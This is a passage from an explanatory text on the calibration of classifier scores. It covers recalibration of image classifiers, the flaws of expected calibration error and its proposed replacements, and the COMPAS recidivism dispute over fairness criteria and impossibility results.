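The total is 900,000, which gives a pooled AUC of 0.90. The score helps decide which group needs more attention, but not whom to test within a group. A pooled AUC also depends on the mix of groups in the data, so comparisons between models can be misleading when that mix changes.

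Perfectly calibrated scores can produce a low cross-group AUC, such as the 0.600 in the clinic's table, though a low value may also be a sign of miscalibration or bias, as Sudjianto and Liu suggest. Squaring the scores in group B only, so that 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 become 0.04, 0.25 and 0.64, makes them miscalibrated. The within-group AUCs stay at 0.754 because the order within B is the same. The gap between the cross-group AUCs widens, with one rising from 0.883 to 0.961 and the other falling from 0.600 to 0.438.

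Squaring B's scores leaves the pooled AUC unchanged. In this example, it affects the order of people from different groups only by breaking ties, always in A's favour. Among people with the same calibrated score, there are as many pairs with a sick person from A and a healthy person from B as there are of the reverse, so the gains and losses in AUC from breaking these ties cancel. The AUC within each group is also unchanged, even though B's scores are now far too low. At t = 0.4, the clinic would no longer flag the 300 people in B with a score of 0.25. A reliability diagram for group B would show the error, because half of those people are sick.

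## Image classifiers: what recalibration changes and what it leaves alone

Unlike the clinic's scores, which were calibrated by construction, scores from trained models are often miscalibrated. Deep neural networks that classify images are a well-studied example. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) found that the networks of the time were overconfident, meaning they were right less often than their scores implied. Dividing a network's raw outputs by a single fitted number removed most of the calibration error.

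An image classifier usually chooses among many classes. For each image it computes one raw number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

The network predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. Guo and colleagues used the confidence as the score and counted an image as positive if the prediction was correct, so the base rate is the network's accuracy.

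They measured miscalibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, sort n images into bins by confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin m by its number of images n_m:

ECE = Σ (n_m/n) |accuracy_m − confidence_m|.

Here is an invented network tested on 1,000 images:

| Confidence | Images | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
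|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25–0.50 | 100 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 0.50–0.75 | 200 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 0.75–1.00 | 700 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The ECE is 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.13. ECE uses absolute gaps, so a network whose accuracy exceeded its confidence by the same amounts would have the same ECE.

### Overconfident networks, then underconfident ones

Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, an early 5-layer network, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour pictures in 100 classes. The ResNet had a lower error rate (28% against 45%), but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while LeNet's confidence was close to its accuracy. The table gives some of their results in per cent, calculated with 15 bins. Temperature scaling is their single-number correction, and isotonic regression is an older method described below.

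| Dataset and network | ECE before | ECE, temperature | ECE, isotonic | Error before | Error, isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 4.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 16.5 | 1.3 | 5.0 | 27.8 | 28.4 |
| CIFAR-100, LeNet-5 | 4.9 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 44.9 | 45.8 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-161 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 5.2 | 22.6 | 23.2 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 5.5 | 1.9 | 4.8 | 22.3 | 22.9 |

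Guo and colleagues' explanation starts with the training loss, which penalises a network for giving the correct class a low probability. Once a network classifies almost every training image correctly, it can still lower that loss by raising its confidence. In one training run, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the loss on test images rose, so the network became more accurate but its probabilities got worse. Guo and colleagues also found higher ECEs in deeper and wider networks, but did not claim to have shown causation.

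Some newer networks do not follow this pattern. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested six networks on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The three newer ones, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, were underconfident. ConvNeXt was right on 86.2% of images and had an ECE of 0.094, while the older Vision Transformer was right on 81.8% and had an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling also works for underconfident networks. It lowered ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016 and the Vision Transformer's to 0.021. The finding held under other versions of ECE and the Brier score.

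Temperature scaling fitted on ordinary photographs can worsen calibration on degraded ones. When noise, blur or fog degrades the images, accuracy falls more than confidence does. This makes older networks more overconfident, but it brings underconfident ones closer to calibration unless their underconfidence has already been corrected. For EVA, the scaling raised the ECE by 0.018 at the fourth of five levels of degradation and by 0.034 at the fifth.

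Medical image models can be overconfident or underconfident, even on the same data. *Calibration-Aware Prompt Learning for Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that on COVID X-rays, BioMedCLIP had an average confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 84%, while MedCLIP had an average confidence of 50% and an accuracy of 79%. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tested three families of recent models that answer questions about medical images and found all of them overconfident, including the larger ones. It is therefore unsafe to assume that a new network is overconfident or underconfident without checking it on the images it will be used for.

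*ADS-C* (2026) describes modern classifiers as systematically overconfident and reports a median confidence above 0.99999 on CIFAR-10. That median alone does not show overconfidence, because a calibrated network could have the same median if it were almost always right on the easier half of the images.

### Calibration of the top class, each class and the full vector

The ECE above measures calibration only for the predicted class. Suppose a network gives each of 100 pictures of moles a probability of 0.6 for benign, 0.3 for atypical and 0.1 for melanoma. If 60 of the moles are benign, 10 atypical and 30 melanomas, the top class is perfectly calibrated, but melanoma is three times as common as predicted. A doctor who takes a biopsy when the predicted probability of melanoma is 0.2 or more would miss all 30 melanomas.

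Class-wise calibration rules this out by requiring the score for each class to match that class's frequency, but it still allows some errors to cancel. Images with a melanoma score of 0.1 might include equal numbers with the vectors (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), with melanoma rates of 5% and 15% respectively. Only calibration of the full vector, the strictest of the three definitions, requires the class frequencies to match every combination of scores.

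Calibration of the full probability vector is very hard to check. With 1,000 classes, hardly any two images have the same vector, and *h-calibration* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) points out that the data needed for a standard estimate grow exponentially with the number of classes. Most published figures, including those of Guo and Hekler, are for the top class.

### Three ways to recalibrate

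Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression all leave the trained network unchanged. Each uses held-out cases with known outcomes to fit a function that maps old scores to new ones. Their effects are easiest to see with two classes, where the score is σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) for a single logit z.

**Temperature scaling** replaces σ(z) with σ(z/T), where the temperature T is the positive number that minimizes loss on the held-out cases. Scores move towards 0.5 when T is above 1 and away from it when T is below 1. With T = 2, the new odds are the square root of the old ones, so a score of 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 0.75 (3 to 1).

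**Platt scaling** uses σ(az + b), where a and b are fitted. Temperature scaling is the special case with b = 0 (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, 2026).

| Original score | Temperature, T = 2 | Platt, a = 1/2 and b = −ln 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

Both functions are strictly increasing (for Platt scaling, as long as a is positive), so neither changes the AUC. Temperature scaling leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged, so it does not change accuracy at that threshold either. Platt scaling can change it, because b shifts the score at which the prediction switches. In the table, Platt scaling moves a case from 0.6 to below 0.5.

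At other fixed thresholds, both methods change which cases the user flags. With a threshold of 0.7, a user of the temperature-scaled scores no longer flags the cases that originally scored 0.8. A lower threshold would flag them again, but the new decisions are better if the new scores are calibrated and the user chose the threshold by weighing the harm of false positives against that of false negatives.

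**Isotonic regression** fits the non-decreasing curve that Dimitriadis and colleagues used for their reliability diagrams. It sorts the cases by score and takes each case's outcome as its initial estimate. Wherever an estimate is higher than the next one, it merges the two and uses the average of their outcomes, repeating this until the estimates never decrease.

| Original score | Outcome | New score |
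|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

The positive at 0.3 ranks below two negatives, so all three cases end up with a score of 1/3. The positive now ties with both negatives, which raises the AUC from 7/9 to 8/9. *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (Berta, Bach and Jordan, 2023) proves that, on the data used for fitting, the new ROC curve is always the convex hull of the old one (the old curve with its dents filled in), so the AUC cannot fall.

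This guarantee does not extend to new data. If a new positive scores 0.6 and a new negative 0.4, the original scores rank them correctly, but isotonic regression ties them.

Accuracy can also rise or fall. At a threshold of 0.5, the user stops flagging the case that previously scored 0.6, which corrects an error in this example. The ties also mean that no threshold on the new scores can separate that case from the one that previously scored 0.3. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026) prove in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* that after any non-decreasing recalibration, the user can flag only sets of cases that some threshold on the old scores would also have flagged.

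With more than two classes, dividing every logit by T keeps the order of the classes for each image, so the predictions and the error rate don't change. Isotonic regression handles one class at a time and then rescales the results to add up to 1. This can change the top class, which is why the error rates in Guo and colleagues' table rise slightly with this method. More flexible methods can make calibration worse. Matrix scaling, which fits a full matrix of weights for the logits, raised the ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 25.5%. It had to fit about 10,000 parameters with only 5,000 held-out images.

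Temperature scaling can nevertheless change the order of the *images* by confidence. Suppose the top logit exceeds the other two by 1 and 10 for one image, and by 1.8 and 1.8 for another. The confidences are 0.731 and 0.752, so the second image ranks higher. At T = 2 they become 0.620 and 0.552, and the first ranks higher. The AUC of confidence, which measures how well it separates right predictions from wrong ones, can thus change, and there may be no new threshold that flags the same images as before.

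### A separate function for each group

If a score is miscalibrated differently in two groups, one function cannot correct both, but an analyst can fit a separate function for each group. If these functions are strictly increasing, they do not change the AUC within either group. They can change the pooled AUC, although squaring group B's scores happened to leave it the same.

Suppose the clinic's scores for group B had been cubed by mistake, so that 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 became 0.008, 0.125 and 0.512. People in B with a 50% chance of disease now rank below people in A with a 20% chance. Taking the cube root of B's scores repairs this:

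| AUC | B's scores cubed | After recalibrating B |
|---|---|---|
| Within A, and within B | 0.754 | 0.754 |
| Sick from A, healthy from B | 0.978 | 0.883 |
| Sick from B, healthy from A | 0.295 | 0.600 |
| Pooled | 0.755 | 0.773 |

The pooled AUC rises even though the model ranks people within each group no better than before. If the recalibration function for each group is exactly right, the pooled AUC cannot fall, because ranking people by their true probability given score and group is the best ranking possible with that information. A function fitted to very few cases from a small group may be wrong and could lower the pooled AUC.

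### Weaknesses of ECE

Published comparisons of recalibration methods rely heavily on ECE, which has several known faults. Wide bins can hide errors because scores that are too high cancel out scores that are too low in the same bin. A method can also fit one set of bins too closely. Huang and colleagues note that zero error with one set of bins does not guarantee a small error with another.

Small samples have the opposite effect and inflate ECE. If a perfectly calibrated network assigns a confidence of 0.8 to all 25 images in a bin, it usually won't be right on exactly 20 of them, and chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.06 between accuracy and confidence. ECE uses the absolute value of each gap, so gaps in different bins add up instead of cancelling. An ECE above zero is therefore weak evidence of miscalibration unless it is larger than a calibrated network would typically produce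 on a sample of the same size.

ECE can also change sharply when scores barely move, a problem that more data or finer bins do not fix. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) considers two equally common cases, one always negative and one always positive. A classifier that scores both at 0.5 is perfectly calibrated. Lowering the first score to 0.499 and raising the second to 0.501 gives each case its own score, so the exact ECE, computed without bins, jumps from 0 to 0.499. With bins of equal width, the result depends on whether the number of bins is odd, which puts both scores in the middle bin, where the errors cancel, or even, which puts a boundary between them.

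ECE can also reward dishonest forecasts. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which the true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. A forecaster who reports them exactly almost never repeats a number, so ECE compares each forecast with a single outcome of 0 or 1 and is at least 1/3. A forecaster who always says 0.5 has an ECE close to zero on a large sample, even though their AUC is only 0.5.

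### Proposed replacements

Błasiok and colleagues propose measuring calibration by the *distance to calibration*, the smallest average change in the scores that would make the classifier perfectly calibrated. In the two-case example, moving each score by 0.001 is enough, so the distance is 0.001 and the jump disappears. The drawback is that scores and outcomes alone do not determine the distance, because it also depends on the cases themselves.

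The *smooth calibration error* needs only scores and outcomes. It is the largest possible average of

w(S) × (Y − S),

where w is a function that assigns each score a weight between −1 and 1 and whose slope is never steeper than 1. Without the limit on the slope, the largest average would be the ECE, since w could be −1 at a score of 0.499 and +1 at 0.501. With the limit, the two weights can differ by at most 0.002, and the error is about 0.0005. Błasiok and colleagues prove that a small smooth error implies a small distance to calibration and vice versa, though the two can differ by as much as a square root. They also prove that no measure based only on scores and outcomes can do better than that.

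For people who keep using binned ECE, they recommend shifting the bin boundaries at random and adding the bin width to the result, which gives an upper bound on the distance. The correction is large for the ResNet on CIFAR-100 after temperature scaling, where adding the bin width of 0.067 to a binned ECE of 0.013 gives a bound of 0.08, even before allowing for sampling error.

Neither of these measures removes the incentive to misreport. Hartline and colleagues prove that on any sample, replacing every forecast with the average forecast never raises the smooth error or the distance to calibration. Their own measure, the *averaged two-bin calibration error*, works as follows:

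1. Draw a cut-off at random between 0 and 1, and split the N cases into those that score below it and the rest.
2. In each part, add up the differences between score and outcome, and square the total.
3. Add the two squares and divide by N².
4. Average the result over all possible cut-offs.

For a forecaster who reports the true probabilities p, the expected square in each part is the variance of the number of positives there. If the cases are independent, variances add, so the two parts together give Σ p(1 − p) wherever the cut-off falls. The forecaster therefore gains nothing by moving forecasts from one part to the other, and reporting the true probabilities gives the lowest expected error. With 100 cases from the example above, the expected error is 0.0024 for the true probabilities and 0.0025 for a constant forecast of 0.5. The difference is small because the constant forecast is also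 calibrated. The measure removes the reward for hiding information, but comparing how informative two forecasters are still requires the Brier score or AUC.

Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, list four properties a calibration measure should have: a low value means the scores are safe to use in decisions, the measure is practical to estimate, it barely changes when the scores barely change, and it extends beyond two classes. They judge that ECE has only the first property, smooth calibration error has the first three, and no existing measure has all four.

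### Grouping loss

Even a perfect calibration measure would miss grouping loss, the variance of the true probabilities among cases that share a score. Grouping loss is difficult to measure in a real network because nobody knows the true probabilities. In *Beyond Calibration*, Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) estimated a lower bound. They used a decision tree to divide the images in each confidence bin into regions, based on the network's internal representation of each image just before the final layer. They used half of the images to choose the regions and the other half to measure the accuracy in each. If a network is right on 80% of the images in one half of a bin and 60% in the other, the grouping loss in that bin is at least 0.1² = 0.01. The estimate is only a lower bound because it misses differences within the regions. They also subtracted the parts of the estimate that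 came from chance differences between small regions and from mixing images with different scores in one bin.

They applied the method to 15 networks trained on ImageNet. They found little or no grouping loss on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but most networks had a substantial amount on ImageNet-R, which shows the same kinds of object in the form of paintings, toys, tattoos and origami. After isotonic regression, ConvNeXt's scores were calibrated overall, but they were much too high for some of these images and much too low for others. Recalibration left the grouping loss unchanged because it gives all images with the same score the same new score. The regions seemed to reflect how realistic an image was or what type of rendition it showed.

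An analyst who knows the type of each image can recover some of the lost information by fitting a separate recalibration function for each type. For example, a network might be right on 80% of the photographs and 60% of the sketches to which it gives a confidence of 0.7. The new scores would be 0.8 for those photographs and 0.6 for those sketches, so a user with a threshold of 0.7 would accept the predictions for the photographs and send the sketches to a person.

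## The COMPAS recidivism score: calibrated by race, unequal in false positives

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial tool that rates a criminal defendant's risk of reoffending on a scale from 1 to 10. In the data that made it famous, Black and white defendants with the same score were rearrested at about the same rate, so the score did not need a separate recalibration function for each race. But among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a score above the "low" range. The developer of COMPAS and the journalists who criticised it both had the numbers largely right. Their dispute led to proofs that no realistic score could have met both sides' standards of fairness.

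### ProPublica's figures

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, reported that COMPAS was biased against Black people. A companion article, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, explains the method. The journalists obtained the scores of 18,610 people from Broward County, Florida, for 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 who were scored before trial, because the county uses COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release, and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. For most of the analysis, they counted a case as positive if the person was arrested again within two years, excluding traffic tickets and some municipal violations.

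Northpointe (now Equivant), the developer, labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The journalists treated medium and high scores as flagged, which set the threshold at 5.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest, flagged | 1,369 | 505 |
| New arrest, not flagged | 532 | 461 |
| No new arrest, flagged | 805 | 349 |
| No new arrest, not flagged | 990 | 1,139 |
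| All | 3,696 | 2,454 |

Of the 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest, 805 had a medium or high score, a false positive rate of 45%. For white defendants, the rate was 23% (349 of 1,488). The false negative rate was higher for white defendants, with 48% of those who had a new arrest receiving a low score, compared with 28% of Black defendants who had one. When the journalists raised the threshold and counted only high scores as flagged, the false positive rates were still unequal, at 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants.

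### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe answered that these were the wrong rates to compare. According to Corbett-Davies and Goel in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, the company argued for comparing how often each label turned out to be right, and also for comparing the AUC within each race. The journalists had divided by the number of people with a given outcome, whereas Northpointe divided by the number of people with a given label. Both sets of rates come from the same counts:

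| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| Share flagged | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate (1 − TPR) | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |
| New arrests among people not flagged | 35% | 29% |
| Concordance | 62.3% | 62.5% |

ProPublica used the three risk labels to calculate concordance, a measure similar to AUC for time-to-event data. Concordance was practically the same for both races, and precision was close. The arrest rates among unflagged people differed by six percentage points, more than chance would usually produce with samples of this size, so the equality Northpointe claimed was only approximate.

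That six-point gap does not show that the scores were miscalibrated, because the low label covers four different scores, and white defendants' scores bunched at the lower end of the scale while Black defendants' scores were spread evenly. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, compared the races at each of the ten scores and found similar arrest rates. The scores are calibrated in a weaker sense. A COMPAS score of 7 is not a probability, but a single relabelling for both races would turn the scores into probabilities that are approximately calibrated within each race.

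Some critics also thought the journalists' threshold was too low and preferred to flag only scores above 7. Chouldechova replies that the error rates also differ at that threshold, and that criminal justice studies estimate the cost of a miss at 2.6 to more than 15 times that of a false alarm. Under the cost formula, those ratios give probability thresholds of 28% or less, which is lower than the arrest rate even among defendants with low scores.

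### An identity that links the rates

Chouldechova explained the gap with an identity:

FPR = π/(1 − π) × (1 − precision)/precision × TPR.

We can derive the FPR from counts. Of N people, πN are positive, and the tool flags TPR × πN of those positives. There are (1 − precision)/precision false positives for every true positive, so the tool produces TPR × πN × (1 − precision)/precision false positives. Dividing by the (1 − π)N negatives gives the FPR.

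The Broward County figures fit:

- Black defendants: 1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720 = 0.448
- White defendants: 0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523 = 0.235

These figures must satisfy the identity, which holds for any confusion matrix with at least one true positive. The identity also separates the sources of the gap. The FPR for Black defendants was 1.91 times the FPR for white defendants, and this ratio is the product of three factors: 1.63 from the difference in base rates, 1.38 from the difference in TPRs, and 0.85 from the slightly higher precision for Black defendants. With the same precision and TPR as white defendants, Black defendants would still have had an FPR of 38%.

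When base rates differ, a tool with equal precision must therefore have unequal FPRs, unequal TPRs or both, unless it makes no false positives. By the same identity, lowering the Black FPR to 23% at the white level of precision would raise the false negative rate for Black defendants from 28% to about 70%. Matching both the FPR and the TPR of white defendants would require a precision of 70% for Black defendants, against 59% for white defendants, so a flag would be stronger evidence of a future arrest for a Black defendant than for a white one.

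### The case for equal error rates

An unequal error rate matters most if a flag brings a harsher penalty. Suppose a court adds 12 months to the sentence of every flagged defendant. On average, this would add more time for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same later conduct, as far as arrests show it. The difference would be 12 × (0.448 − 0.235), or about 2.6 months, among people with no new arrest, and 12 × (0.720 − 0.523), or about 2.4 months, among people with a new arrest.

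Chouldechova ran a more realistic version of this calculation by applying Pennsylvania's sentencing ranges to the Broward data. Black defendants would have received longer average sentences at every level of charge except the most serious, where there were too few cases to tell. The gap in false positives also extended beyond people with long records. Among defendants with no new arrest, the odds of being flagged were about 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and 1.7 times as high after adjustment for age, sex, prior offences and charge severity.

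The main reply is infra-marginality, meaning that the gap in false positive rates can arise even when the court treats people with the same score identically. Adjusting for a few background factors does not rule this out, because risk may still differ between the groups after the adjustment. The argument about sentences also depends on what happens to people who are flagged. Some agencies use risk scores to decide who gets extra support, in which case a higher false positive rate means more help for people who did not need it.

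### The same conflict without a threshold

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about the scores themselves. They consider three conditions:

- The score is calibrated within each group.
- Negatives have the same mean score in both groups.
- Positives have the same mean score in both groups.

If the second condition fails, people in one group get higher risk scores although they "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores". The theorem shows that all three conditions can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

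The core of the proof is short. In a group with base rate π, let x be the mean score of the negatives and y the mean score of the positives. Calibration makes the mean score of the whole group equal to π, so

πy + (1 − π)x = π,

which rearranges to

x + π(y − x − 1) = 0.

Suppose two groups have the same x and y but different base rates. The left-hand side is linear in π and equals zero at two different values of π, so it must be zero everywhere. That requires x = 0 and y = 1. Since all scores lie between 0 and 1, every negative must score exactly 0 and every positive exactly 1.

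If the base rates are equal, the two groups give the same equation, so the argument no longer applies. Giving everyone the base rate as a score then meets all three conditions.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that even meeting the conditions approximately requires either nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. Suppose a score was calibrated at Broward's base rates, and its averages for defendants with a new arrest and for those without one each differed by at most 0.02 between the races. The same algebra shows that Black defendants with no new arrest would have to average below 0.09, which would take a far more accurate tool than COMPAS. The clinic's calibrated score is more typical, averaging 0.46 for healthy people in group A and 0.32 for those in group B.

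The theorem does not establish which condition to give up, and Kleinberg and colleagues make no recommendation. Corbett-Davies and Goel think the theorem matters less than many readers suppose, because in their view the impossibility results mostly reveal conflicts between flawed definitions of fairness. They think a court can still treat people fairly by holding everyone to the same standard of risk.

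### One threshold on estimated risk

Corbett-Davies and Goel made this case with the Broward data by fitting their own model to predict arrests for violent offences, with the COMPAS score as one input. In the data, 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants had such an arrest. The model's AUC was 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, so the much higher false positive rate for Black defendants did not come from worse ranking within that group.

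This is the model behind the thresholds for criminal defendants in the discussion of the clinic. The common threshold of 25% makes sense if society is willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime. The pair that equalises the false positive rates is 17% for white defendants and 31% for Black defendants. (Corbett-Davies and Goel print these two figures the other way round in 2018, which must be a slip, since they go on to say that white defendants face the stricter standard.)

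Under those thresholds, a judge would detain a white defendant with a 20% risk of violence and release a Black defendant with a 30% risk. Swapping the two decisions would prevent more violence while detaining the same number of people. Most violent crime involves people who know each other, so the harm from releasing high-risk Black defendants would fall largely on Black communities.

A critic can accept this arithmetic and reject the assumption that errors do the same harm to everyone. Corbett-Davies and Goel grant that detention might do more harm to Black defendants than to white ones, or to single parents than to people without children, and that either difference could justify separate thresholds. They also accept that past unfair treatment helped to produce the difference in arrest rates, but they deny that this makes the estimates of present risk wrong, and they want policymakers to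 address the causes directly. This will not satisfy someone who thinks a court should not add to a disadvantage that society created, but that person still has to explain why the objection calls for equal false positive rates.

The estimates must also be calibrated for each group subject to the threshold. COMPAS was roughly calibrated by race but not by sex. Among defendants with a score of 7, fewer than half of the women reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. The women's rate was close to that of men with a score of 5. A court that applied a single threshold to the raw score would therefore detain some women while releasing men with a higher risk. Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for women and men, and its Supreme Court approved the practice in *State v. Loomis* in 2016. Northpointe also sold a version for women, but Broward County did not use it, according to ProPublica.

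### Ranking across races

Northpointe compared AUCs that measure how well the score ranks Black defendants against one another and white defendants against one another. An agency with limited places on a programme ranks everyone together, so it also matters how often the score misranks people of different races relative to one another. Kallus and Zhou proposed xAUC, the cross-group AUC from the clinic example, to measure this.

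They trained a logistic regression on the Broward data because the ten COMPAS scores were too coarse for their purpose. Their model predicts the chance that a defendant will *not* reoffend, so a high score is favourable. It was well calibrated overall and for each race.

| Non-reoffender | Reoffender | Chance that the non-reoffender scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | 0.737 |
| White | White | 0.701 |
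| Black | White | 0.604 |
| White | Black | 0.813 |

The model ranks a Black non-reoffender as safer than a white reoffender only 60% of the time, but a white non-reoffender as safer than a Black reoffender 81% of the time. The standard errors are about 0.02, so chance does not explain the difference. The difference does not show in the first two rows, where the model seems to work slightly better for Black defendants. A second algorithm, which optimises the ranking directly, gave almost the same cross-race figures (0.599 and 0.827).

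The model ranked a randomly chosen non-reoffender of either race as safer than a Black reoffender 77% of the time, but safer than a white reoffender only 64% of the time. The gap for non-reoffenders was smaller. Black non-reoffenders ranked as safer than a randomly chosen reoffender of either race 70% of the time, and white non-reoffenders did so 78% of the time. Kallus and Zhou conclude that the model mainly errs by ranking white reoffenders as safer than it should. In one test, it ranked 15 white reoffenders as safer than nearly all the Black non-reoffenders.

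A calibrated score can fail this test without containing any mistake, as the clinic's did, because different base rates make the two cross-group figures differ. If each defendant's score were the base rate for their race, every white reoffender would get a lower risk score than every Black non-reoffender.

Kallus and Zhou also tried to remove the gap by applying an increasing function to Black defendants' scores. This brought the cross-group AUCs to 0.724 and 0.716 and lowered the pooled AUC from 0.743 to 0.730. The ranking within each race stayed the same, but a given score no longer corresponded to the same risk for both races. They use the adjustment to illustrate how much the scores would have to be distorted to equalize the cross-group AUCs, and they recommend xAUC as a diagnostic. They add that calling a gap unfair assumes that non-reoffenders of both races should face similar risks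 of misranking, whatever the base rates.

### Thresholds break equal precision too

Northpointe preferred equal precision as its measure, but a single threshold generally gives groups different precision even when the score is perfectly calibrated within each group, as the clinic's figures of 0.69 and 0.62 showed. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (Benger and Ligett, 2026) works out the best yes-or-no rule that gives groups equal precision, p, and an equal share of positives among people not flagged, q.

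If a rule flags a share μ of a group, then

π = μp + (1 − μ)q.

For a given μ, flagging people from the top score downwards gives the highest possible p, with a random choice among people at the last score if not all of them can be flagged. Mixing this rule with random flagging that ignores the scores lowers p and raises q, until both equal the base rate. Each group therefore has a region of achievable pairs (p, q), and a rule that gives both groups the same p and q must use a pair in both regions. Benger and Ligett prove that the rule with the lowest expected loss lies on the edge of this overlap, and give an algorithm that follows the edge.

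The clinic can equalize p and q between the groups with the smallest loss by leaving group B alone, at p = 0.62 and q = 0.20, and flagging more people in group A, the group with the higher precision. In group A, it still flags everyone who scores 0.5 or 0.8, and adds about 129 of the 200 people who score 0.2, chosen by lottery. The extra tests find 26 sick people and cause 103 false alarms, for a net loss of about 64 units.

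Benger and Ligett applied their method to COMPAS after converting the ten scores into estimated probabilities. The most accurate rule that met their condition of equal precision was nearly the same as flagging white defendants who scored 7 or higher and all other defendants who scored 6 or higher. Its accuracy was 67.7%, slightly below the 68.1% possible without the condition, but a court following it would treat defendants with a score of 6 differently because of their race. Equal precision led to a stricter standard for non-white defendants, whereas equal false positive rates would require a more lenient standard for Black defendants.

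### Does fairness require calibration?

Calibration alone does not make decisions fair, as the example of the bank that relied on postal districts showed. Coarse labels can also hide unfair treatment. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a decision-maker who sorts people into low, medium and high risk, using different cut-offs for two groups so that each label has the same outcome rate in both. An auditor who sees only the labels would find them calibrated, even though some people in one group are detained while equally risky people in the other go free. The remedy in both cases is to examine the underlying risk estimates and the information used to produce them.

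It is harder to say whether calibration is *necessary* for fairness. The philosopher Brian Hedden defends calibration within groups against the other statistical criteria with a thought experiment. Suppose everyone in two rooms holds a coin with its true chance of heads printed on it, and a forecaster predicts heads whenever that number is at least 0.4. If the coins in the two rooms have the same mix of chances as the clinic's groups, the false positive rates are 61% and 32%. The forecaster has used all the available information and ignored which room anyone is in. It is hard to see whom the forecaster has treated unfairly, so equal error rates cannot be a general requirement of fairness.

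The example is less persuasive against someone who objects to unequal error rates only in certain settings. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman holds that equal predictive accuracy bears mainly on what to believe, whereas a decision to punish also involves judging how bad each kind of mistake is. *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (Loi and Heitz, 2021) summarises her view as being that unequal error rates are a concern when they imply that wrongful punishment matters more, relative to wrongful leniency, for one group than for another. Unequal rates alone do not imply this, because a common threshold gives the two kinds of error the same relative weight for everyone.

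Loi and Heitz argue that fairness requires calibration in some uses but not in others. They adopt a definition from the philosopher Lippert-Rasmussen under which, in the cases they consider, a practice is unfair to a group only if it leaves that group worse off. Under this definition, whether fairness requires calibration differs between two examples.

In the first example, Ann and Bob use a film recommender that gives each of them a probability of enjoying a film. Watching a film they like is worth 1, watching one they dislike is worth −1, and staying away is worth 0, so each watches whenever the score is above 0.5. The scores are calibrated for women but not for men. Bob therefore watches some films he will probably dislike and misses others he would probably enjoy, and men end up worse off than women. Men could still be worse off if error rates were equal. If the men mistakenly choose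 films they have a 10% chance of liking, and the women choose films they have a 40% chance of liking, each mistake lowers the average payoff by 0.8 for men and only 0.2 for women.

In the second example, a judge decides on parole based on a label of high or low risk. The label uses different thresholds for men and women, chosen to equalise the error rates, so "high risk" means a different chance of reoffending for each sex. Loi and Heitz count one kind of harm, keeping someone in prison who would not have reoffended. Since this happens at the same rate among men and women who would not reoffend, they conclude that the uncalibrated label leaves neither sex worse off.

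That conclusion depends on whom the average covers. Suppose two groups have Broward's base rates and a false positive rate of 30% each. The share of *all* defendants who are wrongly held is then 0.49 × 0.30, or about 15%, in one group and 0.61 × 0.30, or about 18%, in the other. The groups are equally well off only if the comparison excludes people who would reoffend. The example also ignores the victims of people released by mistake. Loi and Heitz accept that other ways of counting harm might lead to other requirements, which supports their broader claim that whether a failure of calibration is unfair depends on how people use the score.

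### Arrests are an imperfect record of offences

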